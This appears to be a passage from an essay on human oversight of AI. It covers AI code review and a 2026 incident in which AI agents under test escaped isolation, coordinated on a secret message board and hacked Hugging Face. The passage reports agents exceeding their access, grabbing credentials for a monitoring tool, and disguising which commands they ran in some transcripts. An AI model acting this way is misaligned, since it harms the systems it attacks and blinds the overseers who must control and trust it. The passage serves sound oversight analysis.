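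These specifications caught every planted bug in all three experiments. Zietsman acknowledges that this was almost guaranteed, because he wrote each one to target a bug he already knew about. In ordinary work, the writer has to think of the rule before anyone has broken it. A specification also loses its independence if the AI writes it from the same vague request as the code. The experiments therefore show that a specification makes a known rule enforceable, but not how many bugs a typical specification would catch.

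AI reviewers can cover more of the code than people have time to read, and they are good at finding familiar mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that GPT-4o correctly judged whether AI-written code was right in only 68.5% of cases, even with a description of the problem. AI reviewers have improved since then, but without a specification they can compare the code only with what they learned in training, which may include the same mistakes the code's author made.

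Running the same reviewer again doesn't solve this. In Zietsman's third experiment, Claude caught the same three bugs in every round and missed the same two. Adding Gemini would have caught a fourth, which required knowledge of the fuel rule. Even with the other two reviewers added, the group would have missed the medical bug. Litvak found a similar pattern when he tested AI reviewers on psychology papers.

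An AI reviewer may also raise false alarms by rejecting correct code. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen in which language models misjudged whether code met a written requirement, and did so more often when given more elaborate prompts.

The machine critic in the blood-bank experiment worked with a technologist who had already examined the evidence. When one AI writes a change and another approves it, there may be no person who has examined the evidence.

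Zietsman recommends writing specifications first, running automated tests against them, and using AI reviewers only for what the specifications can't cover, such as the structure of the code. This order makes sense for domain rules, as long as someone who knows the rule writes or checks the specification. That person doesn't have to be a programmer. A pilot may not be able to review the fuel function, but can easily tell whether a sentence requiring a 45-minute reserve for jets is wrong.

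## AI agents in 2026: how long people took to notice trouble

A reviewer can reject AI-written code before it takes effect, but an AI agent working on a network can do harm during its run, so its supervisors have to notice trouble while it is still working. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. A week after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

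The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that both were trying to complete the test.

### Who noticed what, and when

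The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, though *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start to 9 July, when agents were already getting out of the test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July.

| Date | Who noticed, and from what sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
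| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to the test and the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert went off after agents overloaded a service and it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and shut the service down; testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's security software linked many weak signals | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the intrusion |
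| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognized credentials that OpenAI had found in the agents' files | The two companies realized they were investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection of the intrusion only to "earlier this week". No single event revealed it. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. It quotes the company as saying thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

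Software may have detected the intrusion some time before anyone paid attention to it. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this one took longer. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, claims that the software detected the attack but failed to get people's attention, and that staff had ignored several days of blocked attempts. Kaspersky relied on Hugging Face's published account and did not investigate the attack.

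By 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Other accounts date this contact differently. Willison (2026) puts it on 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, people familiar with the investigation say the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

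OpenAI connected the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face almost by accident. Nothing linked the two when its staff investigated the alert, but they then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, though OpenAI's report does not give the date.

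The activity that triggered the 19 July alert played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

### The signs OpenAI had already seen

By 20 July, eight weeks had passed since a team at OpenAI saw the message board, and 23 days since the first alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

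On 27 June the responders correctly traced the activity to its source. But the test asked agents to attack software, so suspicious network activity may have looked like a normal part of it. This is an inference, because OpenAI's account of that day records the decision to continue but gives no reason for it. The crew of the Brazilian nuclear plant had a similar difficulty when technicians' tests set off one alarm after another.

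The signs on 5 July were clear. OpenAI repaired the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, reported it to the software's developer and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The repair made sense if the problem was one software flaw, but if agents were working together to get around their limits, they were likely to look for another way. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator's heat also treated one symptom of a larger problem.

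People elsewhere in the company knew more than the leaders of incident response did. Several researchers told investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Researchers might have thought the boards were normal for these models after seeing several, and a responder who had never seen one would not have known to look for them.

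OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its report naturally focuses on the alerts that turned out to matter, so readers can't judge whether the decision on 27 June was careless without knowing how many similar alerts responders had rightly dismissed. The dates also come largely from OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response.

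Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned three organizations and tests going back to April. The public therefore learned of the incidents up to about three months after they happened, but this delay does not show how long Anthropic took to notice them.

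### Long runs, many agents and records too large to read

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 7 July, and some ran for days. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began less than three days later. Once the agents could run code at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of its servers, according to Willison. A supervisor who checked once a day could have missed all of it.

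The agents left a detailed record, but nobody could have read it in time. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word. If each transcript had two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

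Some of the signs in the transcripts were obvious once someone found them. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Almost anyone at OpenAI would have understood that sentence, whereas a nurse needed years of experience to see what a baby's mottled skin meant.

Reading a random sample would help more with a widespread problem than with one that is just beginning. Assuming OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6% of them eventually joined the board. A random sample of 50 agents would then have had a 95% chance of including at least one that had joined. In the first few hours, when about 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been only 12%. A text search for the board's location picked out most of the transcripts METR studied, but a supervisor could run that search only after learning that the board existed.

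METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. A second agent's review of the same behavior suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness. METR saw no sign that its AI agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

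Hugging Face also used AI to analyze its records, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the records of the attack looked like an attempt to carry one out, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

The agents could also make their own records less reliable. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it ran a different command from the one it did. These were small experiments, and METR found no case of an agent using the technique to conceal something important. Axios reports that agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool when they broke into the company's systems.

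OpenAI plans to monitor the agents' written reasoning with software and to respond to incidents through one central process. It had left safeguards out of the test to measure what the models could do, but it argues in its report that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often the guardrails would raise false alarms. In a test that asks agents to hack, they might flag much of the permitted work, and responders would come to discount the warnings.

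A lack of progress might be a more useful early sign. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Like the firefighter with the "egg timer" in his mind, a supervisor could set a time limit for each task and examine any agent that exceeded it. This would produce some false alarms, because some of those agents would just be working on hard problems, but nobody would have to read every transcript.

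### Approving each action

A person could instead approve each action before the agent takes it. At ten seconds each, reviewing the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack would take 49 hours without a break. Most of the actions failed, and the danger came from how the few successful ones fitted together. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they approved a change without foreseeing what else the automation would do.

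People may also approve more readily over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, experienced reviewers of agents' code approved more of it and commented less, though they may have learned which changes were safe. How often people interrupt an agent is just as hard to interpret, because few interruptions could mean that the agent rarely goes wrong or that its user rarely notices when it does.

A company could require approval only when an agent tries to do something with serious consequences, such as using someone else's credentials. Reviewers would then have few enough requests to consider each one properly. This would work only if the company had anticipated which actions were serious and the agent could not bypass the approval step.

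### Article 14 and the limits of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. Companies will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect and deal with anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's internal tests even if it had been in effect, but people overseeing other AI systems may face similar difficulties.

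Critics doubt that people can do what the article expects of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that oversight rules assume reviewers will have enough time however much AI produces. If *V* is the number of items to review, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only when

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Ten people working eight hours a day would need 21 days to spend only five minutes on each of 20,000 agents. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face four days after the tests started.

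Reviewers who run short of time may approve more than they should. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. The examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by about 2.6 years (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2). Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. His argument is theoretical and applies to fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit work. A company that launches its own agents decides how many to run, so it could keep the number within what its staff can supervise, though it would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

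Naito also objects to using AI to check AI, because someone would then have to verify the checker. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, since METR had trouble verifying its AI analysts. But imperfect software produced most of the alerts that people acted on. Article 14 does not require people to read everything themselves, so they might meet it with the help of automated monitoring, as long as the warnings reach someone with the time to investigate and the authority to stop the system.

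The requirement about automation bias is harder to meet in practice than it looks in writing. Awareness may be necessary, but it was not enough to prevent the bias in Parasuraman's participants, who had been warned about their computer, or in the physicians in Pakistan, who had been trained in AI.

A company could test the people who oversee its agents by planting harmless anomalies in ordinary runs and recording which ones they catch, how often they raise false alarms and how long they take to respond. The test would need as many agents running as on a normal day.
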